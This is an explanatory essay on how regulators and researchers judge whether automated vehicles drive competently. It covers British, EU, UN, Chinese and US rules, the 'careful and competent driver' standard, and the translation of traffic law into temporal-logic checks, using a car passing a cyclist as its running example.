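# How to judge whether an automated vehicle drives competently: traffic law, human driving and ethical models

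## What is being judged when a vehicle drives itself?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, without a human driver, within set conditions. Driverless taxis are the best-known use, but others include shuttles on fixed routes, lorries running between depots and cars that park themselves. Before such a vehicle may drive itself on public roads, someone has to decide that it drives well enough. That decision requires a benchmark, which is a standard for comparing the driving and reaching a verdict such as pass or fail. In the short test that human learners take, the examiner assumes much that nobody can assume of an ADS, for instance that a driver who can drive around one town can drive around the next, or will understand a police officer's raised hand.

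Many cars on sale already steer, brake and keep their distance while a human watches the road, but this is driver assistance, which is a different subject. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind the industry's numbered levels of automation, classes features at Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving system (ADS) features. These perform the complete driving task, which includes avoiding crashes or making them less severe. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention.

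### From sensors to steering

Engineers usually describe an ADS as a chain of four stages. Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as a cyclist 25 m ahead, close to the kerb, doing 12 mph. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each, since the cyclist may ride straight on, swing out around a drain or turn off. Planning compares the paths the vehicle could take and selects one. Control converts that path into steering, braking and acceleration. The four stages repeat many times a second.

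The legal definition of the driving task is much the same. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, includes steering, speed control, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination. It separates operational functions, which take place over milliseconds (a steering correction, an emergency brake), from tactical ones, which take place over seconds (choosing a lane, accepting a gap, overtaking).

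An observer at the roadside sees only the end of this chain. If a car passes a cyclist too closely, perception may have placed the bicycle 40 cm too near the kerb, prediction may have missed the drain, or the planner may have had accurate information and accepted a small gap. The engineer repairing the fault needs to know which of these happened, but it matters much less for judging the manoeuvre. This is useful because some developers now train a single neural network to do most of the work, which makes the four stages hard to tell apart.

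The list of things an ADS must respond to is still under negotiation. At a UN working session in May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Other experts noted that the draft rules already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, according to the session reports in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, a page on the vehicle-regulation tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. Some wondered whether the change would require an ADS to respond to insects, and the experts put the matter off to a later meeting.

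### Operating conditions

A manufacturer designs an ADS to drive only on certain roads, in certain weather, and at certain speeds and times. These are its operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. Under the European Commission's rules, an ADS has to recognise, among other things, rain and snow, the time of day, the level of light, fog, lane markings and the category of road. When it reaches the edge of its operating conditions, it has to perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which means slowing to a standstill in the safest possible place, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². Driving competently therefore includes recognising these limits, and an ADS that keeps driving through fog outside its operating conditions has failed even if it drives well.

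Any verdict on an ADS applies only to those conditions. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally depends on the location and circumstances of the intended travel, and the answer may differ from one place to the next. Comparisons with human drivers also depend on conditions. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle "in comparable transportation services and situations" within the operating conditions. Comparing a fleet that works only in dry city streets by day with all human driving, including driving on rural roads and drunk driving at night, could make the fleet look better or worse than it is, depending on which crashes are counted.

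### Approval and monitoring

Before an automated vehicle is deployed, the approving authority has to predict how it will drive among the public. It bases this prediction on the manufacturer's documents and the results of simulations, track tests and supervised road trials. Deaths and serious injuries are so rare per mile that no ordinary trial can measure their rate directly. Monitoring begins once the vehicles are in service and is based on how they have actually driven.

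Britain is setting up checks on automated vehicles both before and after they are allowed on the road. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation from the Department for Transport, sets out three stages: type approval, which tests whether the vehicle meets technical standards; authorisation, which tests whether it can drive safely and legally on British roads without a driver; and regulation in use, with powers to monitor safety data and investigate incidents. A single statement of safety principles is to guide the minister at authorisation and in a yearly assessment of the whole self-driving fleet. The scheme is not yet running, and the minister cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved the statement. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

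The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* treats traffic infractions differently before and after a vehicle is authorised. To be authorised, a vehicle needs only "an acceptably low risk" of committing an infraction, such as running a red light. Once it is on the road, an actual infraction gives the minister a ground to vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the consent of the company responsible, though the minister may choose not to. The two rules are consistent, but the first concerns the probability of an infraction and the second an infraction that has happened, so a benchmark built for approval won't necessarily work for monitoring.

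International rules take a similar approach. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for ADS. As UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will have to run audited safety management systems, show that their test environments are credible, demonstrate that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring and reporting its performance after deployment. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the formal process takes longer. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation 185, which will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties to the treaty object by then.

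A parallel text, a Global Technical Regulation, covers countries such as the United States that belong to a different treaty. It has no legal force by itself. The US road safety agency NHTSA writes in its *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) that each country is expected to start adopting some or all of it into national law, or explain in writing why it cannot.

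### A car behind a cyclist

Most of the difficulties in choosing a benchmark show up in an everyday manoeuvre, passing a cyclist. Suppose a car 1.9 m wide comes up behind a cyclist riding at 12 mph. The lane is 3.2 m wide, with a kerb on one side and a solid centre line on the other. The side of the cyclist farther from the kerb is 0.8 m from it, which leaves 2.4 m of lane for the car.

The car has three options.

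| Option | Gap to the cyclist while passing | Car's far side, measured from the kerb | Position relative to the centre line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind | no pass | within the lane | inside |
| B: pass within the lane | 0.5 m | 3.2 m | exactly at the line |
| C: pass with more room | 1.5 m | 4.2 m | 1 m across |

With these widths, the car crosses the line by one centimetre for every centimetre of room it gives the cyclist beyond 0.5 m. If it stays behind the cyclist instead, each 100 m takes about 19 seconds, compared with 7 or 8 at 30 mph.

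### Ordinary driving, near-crashes and unavoidable crashes

All three options are ordinary driving as long as nothing goes wrong. The European Commission calls this a nominal scenario, meaning a foreseeable and non-critical interaction with other traffic. Such scenarios make up nearly all of any vehicle's time on the road. Competence here means keeping a suitable speed and distance, signalling, obeying the rules, and not obstructing other road users.

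A conflict that the vehicle can still resolve is different. Suppose the car approaches the bicycle at 30 mph without slowing down, so that it closes the gap at 18 mph, or 8 m/s. Time to collision is the number of seconds before two road users collide if neither changes speed or path. In a straight line, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. At a gap of 40 m it is 5 seconds, which is no cause for alarm. At 12 m it is 1.5 seconds. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², which is hard but achievable on a dry road, it needs about 5.4 m of that gap to slow to the cyclist's speed, so the brakes must take effect within roughly 0.8 seconds. If they do, the result is a near-crash, an event in which only a sudden evasive manoeuvre prevented a crash.

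At a gap of 4 m, half a second from impact, braking alone can no longer prevent the collision. If there is no room to swerve either, the crash is unavoidable, and we can judge only how the vehicle crashes. Often this raises no moral puzzle, because braking as hard as possible to reduce the impact speed is plainly the best option. The much-discussed unavoidable-crash dilemma is a special case, an imagined situation in which every manoeuvre harms someone and the choice of manoeuvre determines whom.

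In the example, the three situations are stages of one approach, and which of them the car ends up in depends mostly on what it did at 40 m. A benchmark that looks only at emergencies would give full marks for superb braking to a vehicle that should never have needed it. The European Commission partly guards against this by demanding "anticipatory behaviour" around pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles that cut in. (Component failures, such as a dead sensor, form a separate category in its rules, and can strike at any stage.)

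Monitoring covers some of the three situations better than others. Under the 2022 text of the EU rules, the vehicle must log every collision it detects and the start and end of every emergency operation. It must store a deliberate lane crossing only if one of a few more serious events, such as a collision or emergency braking, follows within 30 seconds. Passing distance is not on the list of events. If the car takes option B or option C and nothing happens, the log need not record the choice. An authority can therefore collect crash and emergency data for years and still know rather little about how the fleet treats cyclists in ordinary traffic.

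### Law, human driving and ethics as benchmarks

The new UN rules do not settle which benchmark to use. Japan's representative, presenting the drafts in March 2026, explained that they rely more on safety management, monitoring and the safety case (the manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) than on strict tests and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports on GlobalAutoRegs. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers choose among several ways of comparing an ADS with a good human driver, without presuming that any one is better. The existing EU rules include legal, human and ethical demands, each of which can supply a benchmark.

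Traffic law is the obvious place to start. An assessor finds the rules that apply to a manoeuvre at that place and moment, and checks whether the vehicle broke any of them. The rules already exist, they bind everyone else on the road, and they were written by a legislature or ministry with the authority to make them. But they were written for human readers, so before a computer can check thousands of hours of driving, someone has to translate each rule into a logical formula and put numbers on phrases like "a safe distance", a process called rule formalisation. In the cyclist example, the assessor checks whether the solid line forbids option C and whether any rule on passing distance forbids option B.

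The second benchmark is whether a good human driver would have done the same, or done better. One way to apply it is to observe how people and automated vehicles drive and compare them. Connected Automated Driving's *Driving behaviour*, a European methodological guide, lists what to compare: trajectories, speed and acceleration, lane position, lane changes, following behaviour, interaction with nearby road users, and how often the vehicle gets into particular situations. Another way is to build a reference driver model, a computer model of how a good human driver would respond in a given traffic situation, and use its performance as the pass mark. Both methods require a decision about which human drivers to use as the standard. The average across all drivers includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk, while British law sets a higher standard, that of the careful and competent driver.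 To judge the car behind the bicycle, the assessor needs to know how long such a driver would wait before overtaking and how much room they would leave.

An ethical model is a formal procedure that ranks manoeuvres by moral criteria. Most of these criteria concern the risk to each person exposed, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause them. One model may prefer the manoeuvre with the lowest total risk and another the one that keeps risk low for the person most at risk, so the two can rank manoeuvres differently. Some moral limits are already law. The European Commission forbids any weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable, and forbids ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of its occupants. Ethical models can also be used outside emergencies. Applying one to options A, B and C requires an estimate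 of the risk each option places on the cyclist, the people in the car and anyone coming the other way, and then a reason for preferring one division of that risk to another.

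## What does the law mean by a careful and competent driver?

British criminal courts have applied this standard for decades, although the Road Traffic Act 1988 words it as "a competent and careful driver". Under the Act, a person commits careless driving if they drive below that standard, and dangerous driving if they drive far below it. The Act does not list what such a driver does. Magistrates and juries decide that case by case, once they know what happened, and they make no allowance for a nervous beginner.

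A minister deciding whether to authorise an automated vehicle has to use the phrase "careful and competent driver" to predict how the vehicle will drive over millions of future miles, rather than to judge an incident that has already happened. Most of the recent rule-making is an attempt to define the phrase precisely enough for that.

### Three candidate standards

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, official bodies that advise on law reform, published their joint report on automated vehicles in January 2022. According to *Automated vehicles*, the British government's 2026 consultation, they had considered three possible standards:

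- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a crash through their own fault
- safer, overall, than the average human driver

Drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers raise the average crash rate, so a vehicle can beat the average without being as safe as a sober, attentive driver. Suppose, for illustration, that sober, attentive people drive 90% of all miles and have one injury crash per million miles, while drunk, exhausted or distracted people drive the other 10% and have ten per million miles. The average is then 1.9 injury crashes per million miles. A vehicle with a rate of 1.8 would be safer than average but would crash almost twice as often as the sober, attentive drivers.

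The no-fault standard is demanding in one way, since many good drivers cause a crash at some point. But it doesn't cover crashes that someone else starts and a good driver would avoid. If a car passes rather close to a cyclist and the cyclist swerves into it without looking, a court may well blame the cyclist, even though a careful driver would have left room for the swerve.

Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The Commissions therefore recommended a law requiring the minister to publish a standard. The government of the day proposed "competent and careful", which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and 39% opposed. Some critics wanted a more ambitious standard, others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions, and many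 wanted to know what the phrase meant.

Parliament adopted it anyway in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which requires the minister to frame the safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with the vehicles than without them. Meeting the first aim does not guarantee the second. If driverless taxis drive as well as careful and competent people but draw passengers off buses, there will be more cars on the road, and total injuries could rise.

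### Ten principles and no number

The draft statement of safety principles came out in June 2026. The Act lets the minister aim higher than the careful and competent driver, but the draft sets the standard at equivalence, the lowest level the Act permits. It contains ten principles. In shortened form, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, including signs, markings and temporary restrictions
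2. keep control at all times, even during unexpected events
3. predict and detect hazards, and respond to them in good time
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably and signal clearly
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with the emergency services
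9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
10. suit the territory where it will operate

Nearly all of these principles describe behaviour. In 2025 the Department for Transport asked the public and the industry what characterises careful and competent driving, and most people named things a driver does, such as braking smoothly or anticipating what a pedestrian will do. Officials sorted the answers into five themes (control, hazards, rules, other road users and conditions) and wrote at least one principle for each. They added the principles on design limits and territory for automated vehicles. Under the territory principle, any human data that a company uses for comparison should come from similar places, and from British drivers who are sober and attentive and follow the rules. That would rule out comparing the vehicle with the average driver, which is an easier standard to meet.

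It seems fairly clear that the car behind the cyclist would fail the principle on rules if it passed with a gap of 0.5 m. That principle covers the whole Highway Code, including its advice, which is not law, to leave at least 1.5 m when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph. Passing with 1.5 m would also conflict with that principle, because the car would have to cross a solid line. Staying behind the bicycle doesn't obviously breach any of the ten principles, even if the car stays there for three miles and a queue builds up.

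Some people had suggested a numerical standard instead, either a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have or performance equal to that of the safest few per cent of drivers. The department declined for several reasons. Early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Danger varies between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions, so local collision rates for human drivers are unreliable. Collision counts would also come too late, because the minister needs evidence before the vehicles are in service.

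A target based on deaths would be impractical, if only because fleets are too small to test it. The 2022 version of the European Commission's approval rules includes an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does at least this well, a company would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A hundred cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take 82 years to reach that total. Testing a target for minor collisions would require far less driving, but the results would be weaker evidence about deaths.

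The British scheme depends on the department's belief that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent people do, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as they are, and road safety will improve. This inference is reasonable for human drivers, because someone who handles town traffic well can almost certainly recognise a fallen tree or a child in fancy dress. It is less certain for an ADS, which may drive well for weeks and then misread something no person would. The yearly assessment of the fleet is meant to catch such failures, and the department also points to encouraging crash records from one American operator, Waymo. Neither helps much in judging a new vehicle from a different company when it applies.

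The consultation closed in September 2026. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), ITS UK, an industry body for transport technology, backed the draft as a sound basis for regulation. The government did not appear to have published a decision by early December.

### What the public made of the phrase

The government tested the phrase on the public before drafting the principles. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) covers six workshops with 84 people from Leicester, Stirling and the villages around Acle in Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Participants watched a video about automated vehicles, questioned an expert and heard an explanation of the benchmark. They then worked through driving scenarios in groups and sorted types of evidence by how much they trusted them. They filled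 in a survey before and after.

| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

This is a big shift, but the workshops probably produced much of it. The organisers showed people a graph of driving quality that ran from dangerous driving up to careful and competent driving, which was well above the average. The researchers concluded that people accepted the benchmark only once they understood that it was higher than average. There was no comparison group, and the sample was not meant to represent the country. The result suggests that people like the standard when somebody explains that it is high, and the "before" column suggests that the phrase "careful and competent" doesn't convey this on its own.

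People also disagreed about how common such drivers are. Most of the drivers thought that the majority of British drivers were already careful and competent, but none of the Leicester non-drivers did. They disagreed about what good driving involves too. Rural drivers expected a good automated vehicle to cross road markings where a safe manoeuvre required it, while rural non-drivers wanted it to follow the Highway Code without deviation. These two groups would therefore judge the 1.5 m pass of the cyclist differently.

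The groups did all tend to describe good driving in terms of behaviour. They seldom brought up casualty figures unprompted, and the department cites this in support of its approach. This is decent evidence about how people will judge the vehicles they meet, but it isn't evidence about whether behaviour predicts safety, which is the part of the argument that needs support.

When the researchers asked survey respondents which single type of evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audit, 16 chose real-world safety results, and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent human driver.

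### What driving examiners can add

Some participants wanted to use an existing standard. One, a driving instructor of 22 years, thought an automated vehicle should drive as well as an experienced instructor. Another proposed the advanced driving test, and others liked the idea. Regulators have been considering similar ideas.

In Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs the driving test, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency on a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. The agencies took the framework that examiners use to assess people and applied it to an automated driving system (ADS). According to *Automated vehicles*, officials intend to use this framework first for companies that want to run commercial pilots, and expect it to help with full authorisation later.

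A driving examiner rides along and records faults rather than checking the driving against a list of principles. On the ordinary British test, which lasts about 40 minutes, a candidate can commit up to 15 minor faults and still pass, but fails for a single serious fault, meaning a potentially dangerous one, or a single fault that puts anyone in actual danger. Examiners have watched thousands of people pass bicycles, so they can tell a tight but controlled pass from a lucky one without a formula for a safe gap. They also mark candidates down for undue hesitation, so the car that trails a cyclist for three miles past several good chances to overtake would collect faults that the ten principles don't clearly provide for.

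The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more specific definition for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane. It would define a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for examiners at the CBR, the organisation that runs Dutch driving tests. Unlike "the top 5% of drivers", these are people an authority can find. It could have a dozen of them drive a stretch of motorway, record the gaps they leave and how early they brake, and compare the automated system's driving with theirs.

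The definition fits competence better than care, though. Someone who drives well in front of an assessor may still drive badly on the way home. One workshop participant asked, "When you pass your test you are competent, but not careful?" An ADS does not drive differently when it is not being assessed, so its care is largely a matter of the measurable margins that its developers build in or train it to keep.

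Examiners can explain what the phrase means in practice, but they can't watch enough driving to assess an ADS. A forty-minute driving test is enough for a person because the examiner already knows a great deal about people. The criteria for an ADS have to cover thousands of simulated and real situations, so someone has to turn the examiners' judgement into rules that software can apply. Those rules need numbers that examiners could do without.

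### The UN, the EU, China and the United States

The UN texts approved in June 2026 are Regulation 185 and the parallel Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation 185 requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but only "as a general concept", as quoted in *Automated vehicles*. Obeying traffic rules is a separate requirement. UN News reported that, according to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the negotiations, manufacturers must demonstrate "compliance with traffic rules" through simulation, track tests and real-world trials.

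The January 2026 draft of the global regulation also included a requirement that sounds much stricter. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes it as saying that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, this resembles the no-fault standard that the Law Commissions considered, which careful and competent people occasionally fail to meet. But the draft contained no quantitative requirements, so in practice the manufacturer has to argue in its safety case that the vehicle complies. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a type approval authority reviews this argument under Regulation 185, while a designated assessor may review it under the global regulation.

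Most of the meaning will therefore come from guidance. Under a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers should explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do and apply the concept, taking national differences into account. They may compare the ADS with a reference driver, as UN Regulation 157 on lane-keeping already does with driver models, or show that it displays the right behaviours. In May 2026 Britain, whose draft relies on behaviours, proposed wording that allowed both approaches. The UN's vehicle forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

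This flexibility could cause trouble. Countries that apply a UN regulation generally accept each other's approvals, so a company might take its vehicle to whichever authority interprets "competent and careful" most leniently. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for authorities also applied to those that only receive an approval. The British representative replied that they applied only to authorities granting one. Much therefore depends on how well the granting authority does its job.

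The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles define unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of manual driving. This test doesn't specify how well the human drives, so it is closer to the "safer than average" candidate than to the British standard. But manufacturers setting their acceptance criteria must also consider data on competently and carefully driven vehicles, where such data exist, which narrows the difference. Because the test uses overall risk, a vehicle that is safer for its passengers but slightly more dangerous for cyclists could still pass. The British draft addresses this by warning against a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

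China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national regulation would build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions. The government published its rules in August, as reported in China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). UNECE's *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes a Chinese testing method that divides driving into 12 core tasks and sets 398 evaluation criteria, which testers check in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads. The method holds the ADS to the same traffic rules as human drivers. A manufacturer knows far better what will fail with 398 criteria than with ten principles, though a long list can still miss situations that nobody thought of.

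The United States is unlikely to write the careful and competent driver into its binding standards. Federal law requires those standards to be specific and objective, as Sidley points out, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles against them. A phrase whose meaning depends on an authority's judgement is poorly suited to such a system. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration was working on new requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. Claims Journal also reported that a week earlier the head of the road safety agency NHTSA had told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with emergency vehicles. This suggests that the new rules may target particular failures. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters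 on behavioural competencies and on following the laws of different jurisdictions. Comments are open until the end of July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so even the voluntary guidance is some way off.

### The reasonable driver

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, consider how a court should judge an ADS after a crash. In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), they borrow from negligence, the branch of law that lets injured people claim compensation from someone who failed to take reasonable care. They propose that courts treat the ADS as if it were a driver with a duty of care towards other people. If a reasonable human driver would have avoided the harm, the "computer driver" would be negligent and the manufacturer would be responsible.

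Suppose the car passes the cyclist with a gap of 0.5 m, clips the handlebar and breaks the cyclist's arm. In an ordinary American product liability case, the cyclist would usually have to show that the product was defective. The lawyers might need experts to go through the sensor logs, find that the perception software placed the bicycle 40 cm too near the kerb, and describe a better design the company could have used. Under Koopman and Widen's proposal, the cyclist needs to show only that a person who passed that closely would have been negligent, and doesn't have to identify which part of the software went wrong.

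Koopman and Widen's proposal would also reject a defence that companies are otherwise likely to try, that their fleet crashes less often than human drivers do. A person who has driven safely for thirty years is still liable for running a red light, and the proposal would apply the same principle to a fleet with an excellent average. The English Court of Appeal was similarly strict with novices in *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), holding a learner on her third lesson to the standard of an experienced driver. An ADS would presumably get no allowance for being a new kind of driver either.

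The proposal is of limited use as a pass mark for approval. A negligence claim requires harm, so nobody could sue over a car that passes a hundred cyclists at 0.5 m without touching any of them. Juries may also reach different verdicts on similar facts. The proposal does help stop the average from hiding individual instances of bad driving. The British scheme could do some of this without waiting for an injury, because the department expects the same behavioural principles to help the minister judge particular collisions, or other instances of driving, once vehicles are in service.

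### Too vague, or too low?

People at the workshops made both complaints. A driver in Stirling, who wanted a definition to feel secure, said, "There are 15 different opinions about what it means." Another participant called the phrase woolly. Several preferred "safe" to "careful" because it sounded more measurable, although it is just as unclear how safe a driver would have to be.

Criminal courts have managed with the phrase for years, which is the usual reply to this objection, but they apply it to one known event at a time, with witnesses, and a driver who wants to avoid prosecution can simply drive more cautiously than the law requires. A developer has to choose a passing distance before anyone has ruled on it, and an extra 20 cm can mean more waiting or more crossing of the centre line. The ten principles are of little help here, since they refer to "safe margins" without specifying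 any. The objection is right about the current draft. The standard can still work, because examiners' criteria, test scenarios and data from good drivers can all supply the missing detail, but most of the decisions will be about that detail, and the government has published little of it.

The people who complained that the standard is too low expect machines to drive better than humans. One rural non-driver didn't think the benchmark should depend on what humans do, and a driver in Leicester wanted the vehicles to be "exceptionally careful and competent". The department replies in *Automated vehicles* that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that when respondents tried, many of the behaviours they listed were ones they had already given for careful and competent driving. It adds that a stricter British rule would go beyond the UN one and delay vehicles that might save lives. One respondent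 also feared that over-cautious vehicles would provoke nearby drivers into driving aggressively.

That last worry is about timid driving, which a higher standard needn't produce. Consider a child who runs out from behind a van. A careful and competent person takes perhaps a second to react and hits the child. An ADS with sensors on every side could have braked in a third of that time, but a software fault prevents it from doing so and it hits the child too. By the human standard, the vehicle has arguably done nothing wrong. Most people would feel that it had, and the workshop participants, who expected automated vehicles to use their faster reactions and all-round vision, would surely agree. The hazard principle, which covers timely action to avoid or minimise harm, might apply here, but the draft doesn't specify whether "timely" means timely for a person or for a machine.

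In other respects the standard is higher than its critics admit. The workshop researchers wanted the government to present it as the level of only the very best drivers, which is odd because in criminal law the same standard separates acceptable driving from an offence. Both descriptions make sense if we consider the amount of driving involved. Giving a cyclist proper room takes ordinary competence, and most drivers manage it most days, but no human driver has ever done it for every cyclist over millions of miles, including in the rain at the end of a long shift.

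## How can traffic rules be turned into automatic tests?

Under the first of Britain's draft principles, a self-driving vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code. Software can check a million simulated journeys against these rules only if each rule is written as a formula that leaves nothing to judgement. Engineers have been working on this rule formalisation for over a decade, mostly with German law. They now have good tools for the logic, and most of the remaining difficulty is in putting numbers on words like "safe".

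### From legal text to formula

Much of this work comes from Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) translates a set of German motorway rules, including the one on following distance, into logical formulas.

The group started with the legal text. German traffic regulations require a driver, as a rule, to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. The regulations leave a lot open, and courts have settled some of it case by case, so they also collected court decisions and legal commentary and consulted lawyers.

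The next step is to split the rule into a condition, a duty and any exceptions. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) write the rule as "if this, then that", or start it with "always" if there is no condition. They add each exception to the condition with a "not" in front of it. For following distance, the condition is that another vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and the duty is to keep a safe distance from it. The exception applies when another car cuts into the gap. The driver behind has done nothing wrong, so the Munich group allows 3 seconds to restore the distance. The group writes all this in ordinary language first, so that lawyers can check it before it is turned into symbols.

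Then each term needs a definition that a computer can evaluate from positions, speeds and a map. "In the same lane" is easy to define, but other terms are vague. Sometimes a court has supplied a number. German drivers may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle, which a court has interpreted as at least 10 km/h faster for lorries. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used the same one. The ban on passing on the right doesn't apply in dense traffic, but there is no legal figure for "dense", so they made a reasonable engineering guess of eight or more vehicles within 20 m.

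The last piece is the formula. Ordinary logic, with its "and", "or", "not" and "if", can describe a single instant, but many traffic rules are about order and duration. Temporal logic adds operators for these. G means "at every moment from now on", F "at some later moment", O "at some earlier moment" and P "at the previous time step". The version that the Munich group uses also allows time limits, so O[0, 3 s] means "at some moment in the last three seconds". With shortened names, the following-distance rule becomes:

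```
G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) )  ⇒  safe_distance )
```

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "if … then". The rule requires that, at every moment, if another vehicle is in front in the same lane and did not start cutting in during the last three seconds, the car behind keeps a safe distance. The middle part of the formula defines the start of a cut-in as the moment when the other car is cutting in but wasn't one time step earlier.

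A program called a monitor then checks recorded trajectories against the formula. The recordings can come from a simulator, a test track or a drone over a motorway. Suppose that 10 seconds into a recording, a car starts to cut in and leaves a gap of 5 m, which is too short. If the gap is still 5 m at 13.5 seconds, the driver behind has broken the rule, and the monitor can report when the violation happened.

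Errors can occur at any of these steps. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify their definitions and generate the monitoring code. This guards against programming mistakes, but it can't establish that a definition matches what the legislature meant.

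### By how much did the car break the rule?

A monitor of this kind returns only "kept" or "broken", so it gives the same result for a car that passes a cyclist 10 cm too close and one that brushes the handlebar. According to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), one advantage of temporal logic is that it can also measure how robustly a vehicle complies.

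The usual method replaces each true-or-false term with a margin, which is positive if the vehicle meets the requirement with room to spare and negative if it falls short. If a pass requires at least 1.5 m, a gap of 1.7 m scores +0.2 m and a gap of 0.5 m scores −1 m. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the lowest margin in the whole recording, so if the gap during a pass measures 1.7 m, 1.4 m and then 1.6 m, the robustness score is −0.1 m.

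The score is useful in simulation, where engineers can vary a scenario step by step and find the conditions in which it falls towards zero, meaning the vehicle is about to break a rule. It works less well as a grade. In the example of the car behind the cyclist, engineers might treat the Highway Code's 1.5 m passing distance as a strict rule, alongside the ban on crossing the solid line.

| Gap to the cyclist | Margin on passing distance | Margin on the centre line | Combined score ("and") |
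|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m (option B) | −1.0 m | 0 | −1.0 m |
| 1.0 m | −0.5 m | −0.5 m | −0.5 m |
| 1.5 m (option C) | 0 | −1.0 m | −1.0 m |

The pass with the best combined score of the three breaks both rules, while staying behind the cyclist breaks neither. The score counts half a metre over the lane marking the same as half a metre too close to the cyclist, and correcting that requires deciding which rule matters more. Because "always" takes the lowest margin, the score also ignores duration. A driver who falls 10 cm short of a safe gap for an instant gets the same score as one who stays 10 cm short for a mile.

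### What is a safe distance?

The best-known attempt to define a safe distance is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS formalises five common-sense rules, which cover rear-end collisions, reckless cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding any crash that can be avoided without causing another. They proposed it as an alternative to proving safety by mileage. They estimated that proving a vehicle meets a target of one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

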